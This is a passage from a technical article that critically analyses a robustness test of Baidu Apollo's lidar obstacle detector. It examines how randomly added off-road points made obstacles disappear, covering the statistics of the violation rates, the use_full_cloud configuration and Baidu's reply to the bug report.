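The 3,000 source frames vary less than 3,000 unrelated scenes would, because at about ten frames a second, neighbouring frames show nearly the same street with the same parked cars. If the file is uncompressed and each point takes up 16 bytes, enough for three coordinates and an intensity, a frame of 100,000 points takes up 1.6 megabytes. The file could then hold at most about 5,600 frames, or just over nine minutes of driving. Each series would have used more than a sixth of those frames, and any two series would have shared about 180 or more. One oddly parked van that Apollo had trouble with could therefore account for many violations.

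Zhou and Sun selected new frames for each series, so they couldn't follow a single obstacle from 10 added points to 100 and then 1,000. They also don't describe any control runs, in which the module would process the same unchanged frame twice.

### How many points could reach the network

Zhou and Sun don't state how they distributed the points horizontally, except that every point was outside the ROI. The distribution matters because Apollo's neural network covers only a square that extends 60 metres from the sensor in each direction, while the lidar reaches 120 metres, and a point outside the square doesn't change any cell features.

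Suppose the points are spread evenly over a disc with a radius of 120 metres. The disc has an area of π × 120² ≈ 45,239 square metres, and the square has an area of 120 × 120 = 14,400. The share of points that land in the square is, on average,

14,400 / 45,239 ≈ 0.32.

So only about 3 of 10 random points, and about 318 of 1,000, could reach the network. Even those would count only with the full-cloud setting switched on.

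Keeping the points off the road lowers the share slightly, to about 30%. A straight road 15 metres wide covers 1,800 square metres of the square and about 3,600 of the disc, which leaves 12,600 square metres of the square and about 41,600 of the disc.

The number also varies from frame to frame. With a share of 0.32, the chance that all 10 points miss the square is about 0.68¹⁰ ≈ 0.02, so the network would receive identical input for both frames in about 20 of the 1,000 pairs. These pairs could have served as control runs if the researchers had saved the positions of the points. A lost obstacle in one of them would mean something other than the added points had changed the result.

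A programmer could spread the points evenly over the disc, or pick a random direction and a random distance for each one, which puts more points close to the car. Another option is to draw the positions from the area covered by Apollo's ROI lookup table, which reaches 70 metres in each direction. The table below gives the average share for four methods, ignoring the small correction for the road.

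| How the horizontal positions are drawn | Share inside the network's square | Points out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over a square reaching 120 m in each direction | 25% | 2.5 |
| Evenly over a disc with a radius of 120 m | 32% | 3.2 |
| Random direction, random distance up to 120 m | 56% | 5.6 |
| Evenly over the area of the ROI lookup table | 73% | 7.3 |

The violations with *n* = 10 may therefore have come from two or three points that reached the network, or from seven. Someone who repeats the experiment with a different method could get a different violation rate for the same *n*, even with identical software.

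The researchers' example of an insect 100 metres away is also outside the limit. The corners of the network's square are 60 × √2 ≈ 85 metres from the sensor, so a point 100 metres away in any direction can't affect the cell features.

### Points that no beam could return

Zhou and Sun had airborne particles in mind, but points with random coordinates don't match how a lidar would detect such particles. A lidar would pick them up only along its beams, and each beam normally returns from the first thing it hits.

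Some of the random points will be behind walls. A laser pulse stops at a solid wall, so a real scan usually has no points there. Reflections are an exception. If a pulse bounces off a shop window and then hits a parked car, it takes longer to return. The sensor's software calculates the distance as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it places the point behind the window.

Other random points will be above the sensor's top beam, where even a reflection couldn't put a point. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) lists the sensor's vertical field of view as 24.8 degrees below the horizontal to 2 degrees above it. The top beam is about 4.2 metres above the sensor at a distance of 120 metres, but only 0.7 metres above it at 20 metres. If the sensor is 2 metres above a flat road and the heights in step 4 range from the road to 4.2 metres above the sensor, more than half of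 the random points 20 metres away would be above the top beam. For points spread evenly over the network's square, the share would be about 40%.

Random points also fall between beams, but this matters much less. Neighbouring beams of the HDL-64E are about 0.4 degrees apart vertically and 0.17 degrees apart horizontally, or 28 and 12 centimetres at a distance of 40 metres. Moving a random point to the nearest beam would therefore shift it by at most 14 centimetres vertically and 6 centimetres horizontally. The point would usually stay in the same cell of Apollo's grid, and the cell's features would hardly change.

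Step 5 doesn't remove any points from the scan, but a real particle can. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022) models a sensor that keeps only the strongest echo of each pulse. If a snowflake's echo is stronger than that of the car behind it, the simulated scan has a point at the snowflake instead of on the car.

This makes the test less realistic but easier to interpret. When Apollo stops detecting a pedestrian, all of her lidar points are still in the frame, so nothing has blocked the view of her. The loss of realism may also be small. On a straight road, a beam from the car to a pedestrian on the road stays above the road, so an insect above the pavement can't block it. The insect would instead block a beam headed for a wall or a hedge.

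The intensities are also doubtful. Yang and Bos identify falling snow partly by its weak returns, but random intensities between the lowest and highest in a frame would include many strong ones. If the frame used the sensor's full scale of 0 to 255, about half would be above 127. However, *DSOR*, a 2021 paper by Kurup and Bos on removing snow from lidar scans, notes that snowflakes close to the sensor can reflect strongly.

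### How many stray points real scans contain

Ordinary scans also contain stray points. For *SemanticKITTI* (Behley, Garbade and colleagues, 2019), people labeled every point in a large set of street scans from an HDL-64E, the same model of lidar. They used the label "outlier" for points of unclear origin, caused by reflections or by errors in correcting a scan for the car's own movement. About 0.03% of the points have this label, according to the dataset's configuration file, *semantic-kitti.yaml*. The dataset has 43,552 scans and 4.549 billion points, or about 104,000 points per scan, so a scan contains about 31 outliers on average.

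This count is probably too low, because the labellers marked stray points just in front of and behind traffic signs as part of the signs. But it also includes points above the road, which Zhou and Sun excluded. Ten extra points is still modest by this standard. Baidu's source frames probably contained a few dozen stray points before anyone altered them. Adding 100 points would roughly quadruple that number, and adding 1,000 would go far beyond what the sensor normally produces in clear weather.

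Snow produces many more stray points. Yang and Bos estimated that scans from two winter datasets contained between 764 and 19,386 snow points per frame with a 64-beam lidar in northern Michigan, and between 142 and 4,447 with a 32-beam lidar in Canada. At the top of the Michigan range, snow made up 28% of the frame. A thousand stray points is therefore plausible for a snowy day.

But Kurup and Bos found most snow points within 20 metres of the sensor. If points were spread evenly over a disc with a radius of 120 metres, only (20 / 120)² ≈ 2.8% of them would be that close, or about 28 of 1,000. The *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020) grades snowfall by the number of snow points within 4 metres of the sensor to the front, back and sides. Light snow means 25 to 249 points in this space, and extreme snow means 750 to 1,500. On most streets, much of that space is above the road,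 where Zhou and Sun added no points.

Dust behaves similarly. *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles* (2021) reports tests in which researchers placed clouds of dust in front of two car lidars. The dust returned less light the further away the cloud was. A car and a truck were still detectable behind a thin cloud 6 metres from the sensor.

An insect 100 metres away would be much harder to detect than nearby snow or dust. At that distance the beams are about 70 centimetres apart vertically and 30 centimetres apart horizontally, so they would miss most insects. Even a direct hit would return very little light. In the snowfall simulation, a particle's echo weakens with the square of the distance, and weakens further because the particle fills less of the beam at longer range. An echo from 100 metres would therefore be less than a hundredth as strong as one from 10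 metres.

The added points are about as numerous as real stray returns, at least for *n* = 10 in clear weather and *n* = 1,000 in snow, but they are positioned differently.

### Testing with inputs that are merely possible

A tester can reply that a robustness test doesn't need likely inputs. In *Testing and Understanding the Robustness of Autonomous Driving Software*, a doctoral thesis from Zhou and Sun's university, Han (2023) describes robustness testing as an attempt to ensure that software doesn't behave badly when its input is invalid or unexpected. A sensor can develop a fault, and a car can meet weather that its developers never recorded. Driving software should handle such cases, or at least report that something is wrong.

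Apollo's network also can't directly recognize an impossible point. The eight cell features in Apollo's specification don't include which beam a point came from or whether a wall stood in the way. A point behind a wall makes its cell occupied, just as a real return would.

This reply is enough to support the claim that Apollo had a fault. If a pedestrian's own points are unchanged, Apollo should still report her, regardless of how a few points got beside the road. Baidu's description of the ROI filter also includes no exception for impossible points.

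The violation rate doesn't show how often the fault would occur on a real drive. To convert it into a risk per hour of driving, we would need to know how often real stray points appear off the road, where they appear, and how the network responds to them. Apollo's network may make fewer errors on real stray points than on random ones, because it was trained on real scans. Frames with points behind walls or above the top beam may be unlike anything in its training data, and neural networks often do worse on unfamiliar inputs.

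Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue that the value of an error found in a test depends on how realistic the test is. When their tool, MultiTest, adds a car to a scan, it simulates the laser beams that would hit the car and accounts for what the car would hide. Some later tests of lidar software change the scan much less. *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (2024), for example, includes tests with random perturbations of less than two centimetres.

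There is some evidence that real stray points can also harm detection. Yang and Bos ran five lidar detectors, all trained on clear-weather scans, on the Michigan frames before and after filtering out the snow points. Filtering raised average precision, a score that reflects both missed and false detections, by 6.72% on average. On the Canadian frames, which had fewer snow points, it made almost no difference. Apollo wasn't among the five detectors, and the filter removed snow above the road as well as beside it. To test Apollo more directly, researchers could copy real off-road outliers from other HDL-64E scans into Baidu's frames, keeping their original distances, heights and intensities, and compare the results with those for random points.

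## How often obstacles disappeared

Apollo listed fewer obstacles in 27 of 1,000 pairs when Zhou and Sun added 10 points to each frame, and in about a third of the pairs when they added 1,000 points. The table gives their reported results. The 95% intervals were calculated from the counts using Wilson's method, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a percentage.

| Added points (*n*) | Share of a 100,000-point frame | Violations in 1,000 pairs | Violation rate | 95% interval |
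|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 27 | 2.7% | 1.9–3.9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 121 | 12.1% | 10.2–14.3% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 335 | 33.5% | 30.6–36.5% |

Each violation counts once, however many obstacles disappear. Zhou and Sun published before-and-after pictures of two violations. Apollo no longer detected three cars inside the ROI after they added 1,000 points in one case, and no longer detected a pedestrian after they added only 10 in the other. Apollo's display marks pedestrians in pink, and the small pink mark in the before picture is missing from the after picture.

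The list of obstacles can also get shorter when Apollo merges two of them or stops reporting a false one. The pictures show that at least some violations were more serious than that, but they cover only two selected cases, so they can't show what share of the 483 violations involved a real car or person.

### Cars, pedestrians and cyclists

Zhou and Sun counted violations separately for each of the four obstacle types and found some in all of them. Cars had the highest rate, followed by pedestrians, cyclists and unknown obstacles.

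Small objects may still be easier to lose despite this order, because the rates are shares of all pairs of frames and so depend on how many obstacles of each type were on the road. Suppose every frame contains eight cars, and one frame in ten contains a pedestrian. If each car has a 0.3% chance of disappearing and each pedestrian a 3% chance, a car will disappear in about 24 of every 1,000 pairs and a pedestrian in only 3. Cars would top the ranking even though each pedestrian was ten times as likely to disappear. A fair comparison would divide each type's losses by the number of obstacles of that type in the source frames.

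Changes of type also affect the order. Each car that Apollo reclassifies as unknown can hide the loss of an unknown obstacle, which may partly explain why the unknown type had the lowest rate.

### How precise the rates are

Zhou and Sun drew their frames at random from one recording, so the intervals are reasonable estimates of the rates they would have found by testing every frame in it. The intervals are too narrow for driving in general, because neighbouring frames are so similar.

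A formula from survey statistics gives an idea of the difference. Divide the drive into stretches with *m* tested frames each, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the results for two frames from the same stretch. The 1,000 frames are then worth about

1,000 / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. If the recording lasts about nine minutes, it has roughly 56 stretches of ten seconds, with about 18 tested frames in each. The value of *ρ* is unknown, but if it were 0.2, the 1,000 frames would be worth about 227. The intervals would widen to about 1.3–5.7%, 8.5–17.0% and 27.7–39.9%.

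Even these wider intervals don't overlap, so the increase with the number of points is very unlikely to be due to which frames Zhou and Sun happened to sample. But the calculation only accounts for differences between parts of the same drive, not for how results might differ in another city, on a rainy night or with a different sensor.

### Why the rate rose so slowly

Each series used ten times as many points as the one before, but the violation rate rose only 4.5-fold and then 2.8-fold. Some slowdown is inevitable because a rate can't exceed 100%. To see how much, suppose that every added point has the same small chance *p* of removing an obstacle, whatever the frame and whatever the other points do. The chance that at least one of *n* points removes an obstacle is then

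1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each point independently had the same probability *p* of causing a miss, the miss rate for *n* points would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The observed rate of 2.7% for 10 points gives *p* ≈ 0.27%. The predicted rates are then 1 − 0.973¹⁰ ≈ 24% for 100 points and 1 − 0.973¹⁰⁰ ≈ 94% for 1,000 points, but the observed rates were 12.1% and 33.5%.

Chance variation in the first series can't easily explain the gap. Even if the true rate for 10 points were only 1.9%, the bottom of its interval, the predictions would still be about 17% and 85%. Many points fall outside the area the neural network covers, but that doesn't explain the gap either, because the share is about the same in every series and only lowers the average *p*.

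One likely explanation is that frames differ in how easily they lose an obstacle. Some contain a borderline detection, such as a distant pedestrian whose confidence score is barely above Apollo's threshold, and a few points may be enough to remove it. Others contain only nearby cars with high scores. Ten points would make Apollo miss an obstacle in some of the most fragile frames, and 100 points would do so in most of them, so adding more would have less effect.

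For example, suppose that in 8% of frames each added point has a 3% chance of causing a violation, in another 32% the chance is 0.16%, and in the remaining 60% it is zero. The expected rates are then 2.6%, 12.4% and 33.5%, almost exactly as observed. The assumed values were chosen to fit these three results, which is easy with so many values to adjust, so the fit shows only that differences between frames could explain the whole gap.

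The other explanation is that new obstacles offset lost ones under the count rule. A loss and a gain would rarely happen in the same frame with 10 points, but they often could with 1,000.

A rate of 2.7% for 10 points implies about 19% for 100 points and 41% for 1,000 if all frames are equally fragile and the numbers of losses and gains follow independent Poisson distributions with the same mean. The Poisson distribution is the usual model for counts of rare events.

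| | 10 points | 100 points | 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 2.7% | 12.1% | 33.5% |
| Points act alone, losses only | 2.7% | 24% | 94% |
| Points act alone, equal losses and gains | 2.7% | 19% | 41% |
| Some frames more fragile, losses only | 2.6% | 12.4% | 33.5% |

Losses hidden by gains could therefore explain much of the gap at 1,000 points, but less of it at 100. Both explanations may be partly right. A tester could separate them by adding random points to each frame a hundred times, using a new set each time. If fragile frames are the main cause, the violations will be concentrated in a minority of frames. Matching the obstacles on the two lists would show how many losses the gains had hidden.

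*Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* provides some independent evidence of borderline detections in Apollo. When about one in 10,000 of the points on the obstacles themselves were removed, at most two per scan, Apollo 5.5, a later version, detected 2.5% fewer obstacles. The paper attributes this to Apollo's reliance on a combined confidence score, which fell below the threshold without those points. Three of the other four detectors tested lost no detections.

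### What a run with no added points would show

Zhou and Sun report no control runs on unchanged frames, so some violations could be run-to-run variation. Software that runs a neural network on a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the rounding. If an obstacle's confidence score is close enough to a threshold, that change could remove the obstacle.

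Detectors differ in how much their output varies between runs. In the same robustness study, the researchers ran each model five times on identical input. PointPillar gave identical results every time, while PointRCNN varied by four to seven obstacles out of roughly 13,000. The study gives the results for PointRCNN and Apollo as medians of the five runs, which suggests that Apollo's output varied too. Part of the 2.5% drop could therefore be run-to-run variation.

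In Zhou and Sun's experiment, such variation would have affected all three series about equally, because each used the same software and frames from the same recording. It could explain a rate of 2.7% in every series, but not the rise to 12.1% and 33.5%. So the added points must have had an effect in at least the two series with the higher rates.

The result for 10 points is less certain. Some or even all of the 27 violations could have occurred without added points, and the same is true of the pictured pedestrian's disappearance. The claim that 10 points can hide a person is the finding most likely to be quoted, and it most needed a control. If a thousand unchanged pairs had produced no violations, that would have put the background rate below about 0.4% and shown that the added points caused nearly all of the 27 violations. Running each of the pedestrian's two frames a few dozen times would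 have settled that case.

### Hiding obstacles or changing the list at random

The number of pairs in which the list grew also matters. If no points were added, the choice of which run to call "before" and which to call "after" would be arbitrary, so the list would grow as often as it shrank, apart from chance.

The added points might likewise disturb the network's predictions in both directions, pushing some real obstacles below a threshold and lifting other groups of points above it. If Apollo's obstacle lists grew about as often as they shrank, the points would be making detection unstable without tending to hide obstacles. If the lists shrank clearly more often, the points would tend to make Apollo report fewer obstacles.

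A sign test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. If the pairs were independent, 27 shorter lists would be significantly more than half at the usual 5% level if there were 13 or fewer longer ones. For 335 shorter lists, the limit would be about 285 longer ones. The real limits would be lower because the frames are related.

The added points probably didn't become obstacles themselves. They were scattered singly off the road, and off-road points don't count towards the minimum number a candidate needs. Even concentrated groups of points rarely pass for an object. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao and colleagues inserted the points from a real laser attack on a lidar into Baidu's recordings, then placed them at other angles, but Apollo never detected a fake obstacle. Any extra obstacles in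 Zhou and Sun's test more likely came from points already on the road that had just missed a threshold in the source frame, or from one obstacle splitting into two.

Instability would still be a fault, because Apollo's two obstacle lists would still contradict each other, and a false cyclist in one run doesn't make up for a missed pedestrian in another. But it would change what the 2.7% violation rate means. The rate would cover only the pairs in which obstacles disappeared, and obstacles would have appeared in a similar share of pairs.

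### From frames to driving

The 2.7% is the share of altered frames in which the lidar obstacle module reported fewer obstacles. Zhou and Sun interpret it as a probability that 10 random points could cause a driverless car to fail to detect an obstacle on the road, which is more than the experiment showed. The chance of missing a particular pedestrian would usually be lower, because a frame may contain many obstacles. The figure also doesn't measure how often a car encounters 10 such points.

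The module processes about ten frames per second. If every frame contained 10 new random off-road points, a rate of 2.7% would mean about 16 violations per minute. Most would matter little if each lasted only one frame, because a car at 50 kilometres per hour would travel just 1.4 metres before the missing obstacle reappeared in the next frame.

A gap of half a second is more serious, because the car travels about 7 metres in that time. If violations in successive frames were independent, the chance of five in a row starting at a given frame would be 0.027⁵, or about one in 70 million, with 10 points per frame. With 1,000 points it would be 0.335⁵, or one in 237. But a pedestrian with a borderline score in one frame will probably have one in the next too. In the example with fragile frames, the most fragile 8% have a violation rate of 26% with 10 points, so the chance of five in a row on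 a fragile stretch of road would be about one in 800. Zhou and Sun tested frames drawn at random, so they didn't measure how long an obstacle stays missing.

Their test also stopped before the stages that could fill such gaps. *Characterizing Perception Module Performance and Robustness in Production-Scale Autonomous Driving System* describes these stages in Apollo 3.5, a later version. The camera tracker predicts where earlier obstacles should be now, matches them with new detections, and eventually discards earlier obstacles that it can no longer match. The lidar tracker similarly matches each new obstacle to an existing track. Such a system can keep track of a pedestrian who is missing for one frame, but only if it has already detected them, so a lapse just as someone steps into the road could still delay braking.

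Other sensors can also help. According to Apollo's specification, the version Zhou and Sun tested combined obstacles detected by lidar with those detected by radar. Version 3.5 combined lidar with cameras, and Toschi and colleagues measured how well this protected it from lidar noise. They deleted 25% or 50% of the lidar points at random, or shifted every point by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and compared the detections with those from the unaltered data. The noise degraded the combined output less than the lidar output alone. However, lidar noise degraded the combined output more than camera noise did, and they concluded that Apollo relied heavily on lidar.

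*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) reports a similar result. It tested Apollo in simulated driving with a camera, a lidar, and both together, for 300 rounds each. The combination was much more precise than lidar alone, and the camera alone did worst. A second sensor therefore reduces the danger from a lidar error, but a camera may not detect every pedestrian that the lidar misses. Neither study added stray points beside the road, so the share of Zhou and Sun's violations that would have remained after tracking and fusion is unknown.

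## Why points off the road could affect obstacles on it

According to Baidu's documentation, Apollo's ROI filter rejects off-road points. Yet Apollo listed fewer obstacles in a third of the pairs with 1,000 added points, so some of those points must have influenced a stage after the filter.

The most likely reason is Apollo's use_full_cloud option. When it is on, Apollo computes the cell features from every point in the frame, including those off the road. This explanation is an inference from the documentation. Zhou and Sun don't name a cause, and neither does Baidu in the part of its reply that they quote. Baidu did suggest retraining the network on altered scans, which would help only if the added points reached it.

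### A text and a table that disagree

According to Apollo's specification, the filter's output "includes only the points inside the ROI", and Apollo feeds this output into the segmentation stage. But the specification's table of settings for that stage lists use_full_cloud as true by default.

The text therefore describes what happens with the setting off, while the table lists it as on. Both could be partly right, because the segmentation stage receives the whole frame along with the filter's list of indices. Apollo could compute the network's input features from the whole frame and use the indices afterwards to report only obstacles on the road.

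In their study of laser attacks, Cao and colleagues describe Apollo the way the text does. They write that the ROI filter first removes the points off the road, and that Apollo then maps the remaining points to the 512 × 512 cells. Their description deserves some weight because they examined Apollo's processing closely enough to model how extra points change the features. But their attack was meant to create fake obstacles about five metres in front of the car. Points on the road ahead count under either setting, so a mistake about off-road points would not have affected the attack.

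Toschi and colleagues also say the filter discards points before Apollo computes the features. They studied version 3.5, whose network had an 864 × 864 grid and four features per cell instead of eight. Baidu had changed the network by then, so even an accurate description of version 3.5 doesn't show what the earlier version did.

### The default in early 2018

The default in the release that Zhou and Sun tested is unconfirmed. The documentation site that contains the table also has a page on Apollo 2.5, dated April 19, 2018, so Baidu added to the site after the test and may have changed the table too. Zhou and Sun's article quotes the specification's text but not its table of settings.

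Two pieces of evidence suggest that the table describes the right generation of the software. The specification combines lidar with radar, as version 2.0 did but version 2.5 didn't. The table's grid size, range and two main thresholds also match the values that Cao and colleagues give. But they may have copied those values from the documentation, so the match isn't fully independent evidence.

Even a correct table would give only the documented default. Apollo reads its settings from a configuration file, which can contain a different value, and the code may not match the documentation. The developers of Autoware, another open-source driving system, adapted Apollo's segmentation method and warn that the parameters in Apollo's design document "have been modified and are out of date". They don't say which parameters changed or when.

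The specification names the configuration file, cnnseg.conf. To confirm the diagnosis, someone would have to find use_full_cloud in the early-2018 copy of that file and trace the option through the code that computes the features. They would also need to know whether Zhou and Sun used the file unchanged.

### What one added point does

Suppose a pedestrian is crossing the road 20 metres ahead, and the tester adds one point above the pavement, 15 metres ahead of the sensor and 8 metres to the left. The point is 1.2 metres above the ground and has an intensity of 130. The ROI filter leaves it out of the list of indices because it is off the road. With the full-cloud setting on, Apollo still uses the point to compute the features of the cell it falls in.

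The effect depends on what else is in that cell. The table compares an empty cell with one that contains 20 points from a hedge, on the assumption that Apollo fills an empty cell's features with zeros. The table omits direction and distance because they never change.

| Cell feature | Empty cell, before → after | Hedge cell, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum height | 0 → 1.2 m | 1.5 → 1.5 m |
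| Intensity of the highest point | 0 → 130 | 40 → 40 |
| Mean height | 0 → 1.2 m | 0.80 → 0.82 m |
| Mean intensity | 0 → 130 | 30 → 34.8 |
| Count | 0 → 1 | 20 → 21 |
| Occupied | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

The point changes six of the eight features in the empty cell, some of them by a lot, but only three in the hedge cell, and those only slightly. Most random points land in empty cells, because most of the grid is empty.

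Ten added points can alter at most 10 of the 262,144 cells, or 0.004%. Each cell has eight features, so the network receives about 2.1 million numbers, and at most 60 of them change. For the network to miss the pedestrian, the effect of the change has to spread from the cell above the pavement to the cells she occupies.

The network's convolutional layers can spread it. In the simplest case, with one number per cell, a layer's output for each cell is

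*y* = max(0, *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …).

Here *x*₁, *x*₂, … are the numbers in the cell and its neighbours, *w*₁, *w*₂, … are the weights, and *b* is a constant. If each sum covers a block of 3 × 3 cells, the altered cell contributes to nine sums, and a change of Δ in it changes each sum by Δ times its weight in that sum. After a second layer of this kind, the change can reach 5 × 5 = 25 cells, and after a third, 7 × 7 = 49.

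An added point can change the network's input without changing the list of obstacles, because some of the change is lost as it passes through the layers. For example, if the point raises a sum from −3 to −1, the layer outputs zero in both cases. Small weights can also shrink the effect, and the effects of several neighbours can cancel out.

The change travels much further once the encoder lowers the resolution, because each step then covers more ground. Toschi and colleagues count 15 convolutional layers in version 3.5, as many as in the 16-beam version. Suppose that these layers each cover 3 × 3 positions, and that the encoder runs three of them at full resolution, then three more after each of four halvings. A change could then spread by

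3 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) = 93 cells

in each direction, or about 22 metres, before the decoder spreads it further. The exact layout may have been different, but a network of this depth can easily connect a pavement to the middle of the road. The influence is usually weaker near the edge of this range than close to the altered cell.

This limited reach may be one reason why 10 points seldom removed an obstacle. In the example, a point can affect the pedestrian's cells through the encoder only if it lands in a square about 44 metres wide, centred on her. If the tester spreads 10 points evenly over the lidar's 120-metre range, and we ignore the road's area, the chance that at least one lands in that square is about 35%. With 100 points, it is about 99%.

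If the change reaches the pedestrian's cells, the network's predictions for them shift. The shift is usually harmless, but she can go undetected if her scores were barely above a threshold. *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* reports that in tests of five such detectors, including Apollo's, random perturbations of less than two centimetres changed detection counts by up to 17.5%.

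### Points on the edge of the map

A point just outside the road could also pass the filter. The filter's lookup table has cells 0.25 metres wide, so a cell at the kerb may cover both road and pavement. If Apollo marks the whole cell as road, the filter would accept the points on the pavement too, and they would reach the network even with the full-cloud setting off.

The strip where this can happen is narrow. Take a straight road that runs parallel to the grid and crosses the network's whole square, which is 120 metres wide. Suppose the filter wrongly accepts a strip as wide as a full cell along both edges. The two strips cover 2 × 120 × 0.25 = 60 square metres, while the lidar's range contains about 41,600 square metres of off-road area. If the added points are evenly spread, the chance that at least one of *n* points lands in a strip is

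1 − (1 − 60 / 41,600)ⁿ.

With 10 added points, the chance that at least one lands in an edge strip is 1.4%, or about 14 of 1,000 frames. Zhou and Sun found 27 violations, so on such a road the strips couldn't explain them all, even if every point in a strip removed an obstacle. With 100 points the chance is 13.4%, and the observed violation rate was 12.1%. For the strips to explain that rate, Apollo would have to miss an obstacle in about nine out of ten frames with a point in a strip, which is hard to believe of single points at the kerb.

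The chance would be higher at a junction, which has more edges, but the strips would usually be narrower than a full cell. Zhou and Sun ran Apollo to identify the ROI for each frame, so the problem may not have arisen. If they checked their random positions against Apollo's lookup table, the filter would have rejected every added point.

Run-to-run variation might explain the 27 violations with 10 points, but not the higher rates with more points. The full-cloud setting can explain that increase without requiring the points to land in a particular strip.

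### Experiments that would separate the causes

The most direct experiment is to turn the full-cloud setting off and repeat the test. Off-road points would then have no effect on the cell features, so the network would receive identical input for both frames. A second experiment is to run Apollo twice on each source frame with no added points. The table lists the results expected under each explanation if it is the only cause, and includes two further tests that change only where the points are placed.

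| Test | Full-cloud setting | Edge of the map | Run-to-run variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points added, setting off | No violations | Violations | Violations |
| No points added | No violations | No violations | Violations |
| Points added at least 1 m from the road | Violations | No violations | Violations |
| Points added only beyond 85 m | No violations | No violations | Violations |

In the last test, every added point is outside the square that the network covers.

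Turning the setting off might make Apollo worse at detecting obstacles in general, if Baidu trained the network on full frames. The comparison would still be fair because Apollo would process both frames in each pair with the same setting. The 1,000-point series would be the best one to repeat because it produced 335 violations, so a drop to nearly zero would be easy to see.

If violations still occurred with the setting off and the points well away from the road, but not in the control runs, none of the three explanations would be enough. Some other part of the code would have to be using off-road points, and a programmer would have to trace which part.

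The quickest check is to save the 2.1 million feature values for a source frame and its follow-up frame and compare them, which doesn't require running the network. If all the values are the same, the full-cloud explanation is wrong for that pair. If they differ exactly in the cells where the tester added points, those points reached the network's input. A programmer could then restore the original values one cell at a time until the missing pedestrian reappeared, which might identify a single point that caused the miss.

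### Bug or design choice

Baidu may have given the network off-road points on purpose. If a lorry were parked with two wheels on the pavement, the filter would remove the points from the part over the pavement, and the network would have to recognize the lorry from the rest. Walls and hedges can also help, because a flat surface that continues for 30 metres along the road is unlikely to be the side of a van.

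*Obstacle Detecting Method and Apparatus, Device and Storage Medium* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a Baidu patent, supports the idea that the company wanted the network to use an obstacle's surroundings. It describes a method much like Apollo's, in which a convolutional network predicts obstacles from a grid seen from above. Baidu filed the US application on March 7, 2018, three days before Zhou and Sun reported the fault. The inventors write that older methods, which built each obstacle by joining nearby points, were inaccurate because they relied only on local information, and that the new method avoids this by feeding the features of all cells into the network together.

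The patent's flow chart has no ROI filter between collecting the points and projecting them onto the grid. However, the patent doesn't describe the software that Zhou and Sun tested, and its example grid has 640 × 640 cells. A network can also use context from within the road area alone. The patent does show that Baidu's engineers regarded dependence on distant cells as an advantage.

That dependence also lets a point above the pavement affect a pedestrian in the road. Zou and colleagues suggest running an older, rule-based detector on the cells their network didn't select, in case the network missed distant or partly hidden obstacles. Such a detector could also help in Zhou and Sun's test. If it groups points by distance alone, a random point on the far pavement can't split up the pedestrian's points. Apollo's specification doesn't include this second detector.

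Autoware provides some evidence, though mixed, about what happens without the filter. Its *lidar_apollo_segmentation_tvm_nodes* component, derived from Apollo's segmentation stage, has no ROI filter, and the documentation lists this as a known limit that "may negatively impact performance". If unfiltered background does harm detection, Apollo's full-cloud setting would have the same drawback.

The warning comes with no measurements, and "performance" could refer to several things. Without a filter, the software might report more false obstacles among trees and buildings, or have more points to process. Autoware's component also removes the ground points first and leaves out four of Apollo's eight features by default, so its network receives different input from Apollo's with or without the filter. The note describes the filter in nearly the same words as Apollo's specification, and whoever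 wrote it may have relied on that text without checking which points reached Apollo's network.

A second component, Autoware's *lidar_apollo_instance_segmentation*, downloads networks that Baidu trained, including one for the HDL-64E, and has no ROI filter among its listed settings. Its developers evidently consider Baidu's networks usable on scans that include the background. But they set the default confidence threshold to 0.8, while Apollo's is 0.1. A higher threshold would remove many doubtful detections but could miss more real obstacles. The documentation gives no reason for the change, so it may be unrelated to the missing filter.

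How to repair Apollo depends on what Baidu intended. If the network was supposed to receive only ROI points, as the text describes, the default setting is a bug, and changing it to false would keep off-road points out. That change would work well only if Baidu had trained the network on filtered frames. A network trained on full frames would receive frames with no walls, trees or pavements beside the road, and might miss more obstacles.

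If the network was supposed to receive the full frame, the setting is correct and the text is wrong. Zhou and Sun's rule then tests whether the network has learned to ignore irrelevant points, not whether the filter removes them. Apollo could miss the pedestrian even if the filter worked perfectly. Correcting the text would not prevent this, so Baidu would have to make the network more robust.

In either case, the written specification and the documented default disagree. A tester who starts from the text, as Zhou and Sun did, will expect off-road points to have no effect, while one who starts from the default in the table will expect some effect and have to decide how much is acceptable.

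## Baidu's reply and later changes to Apollo's lidar software

Zhou and Sun reported the missed obstacles to Baidu on March 10, 2018, as issue 3341 in Apollo's public GitHub repository. On the evening of March 18, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Apollo's perception team replied to the report at 10:25 p.m. Arizona time on March 19, about 24 hours after the crash. The crash may have prompted the reply, but nine days is also an ordinary wait for a bug report on a public project.

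According to Zhou and Sun, the team acknowledged the problem in its reply with the words "It might happen" and suggested that "models can be fine tuned using data augmentation". Fine-tuning means training a finished network a little further on new examples. Data augmentation produces such examples by altering existing ones.

Zhou and Sun treat this as confirmation of the error. In the quoted words, the team accepted that off-road points could make an obstacle disappear, but didn't give a cause, confirm how often it happens, or mention the ROI filter, which should have made the failure impossible if it worked as documented. By recommending more training, the team treated the failure as a weakness of the neural network and not as a bug in the code around it. Zhou and Sun don't mention a fix or any further exchange in their article, published a year later, so it is unclear how the issue ended.

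### What the Uber car's sensors detected

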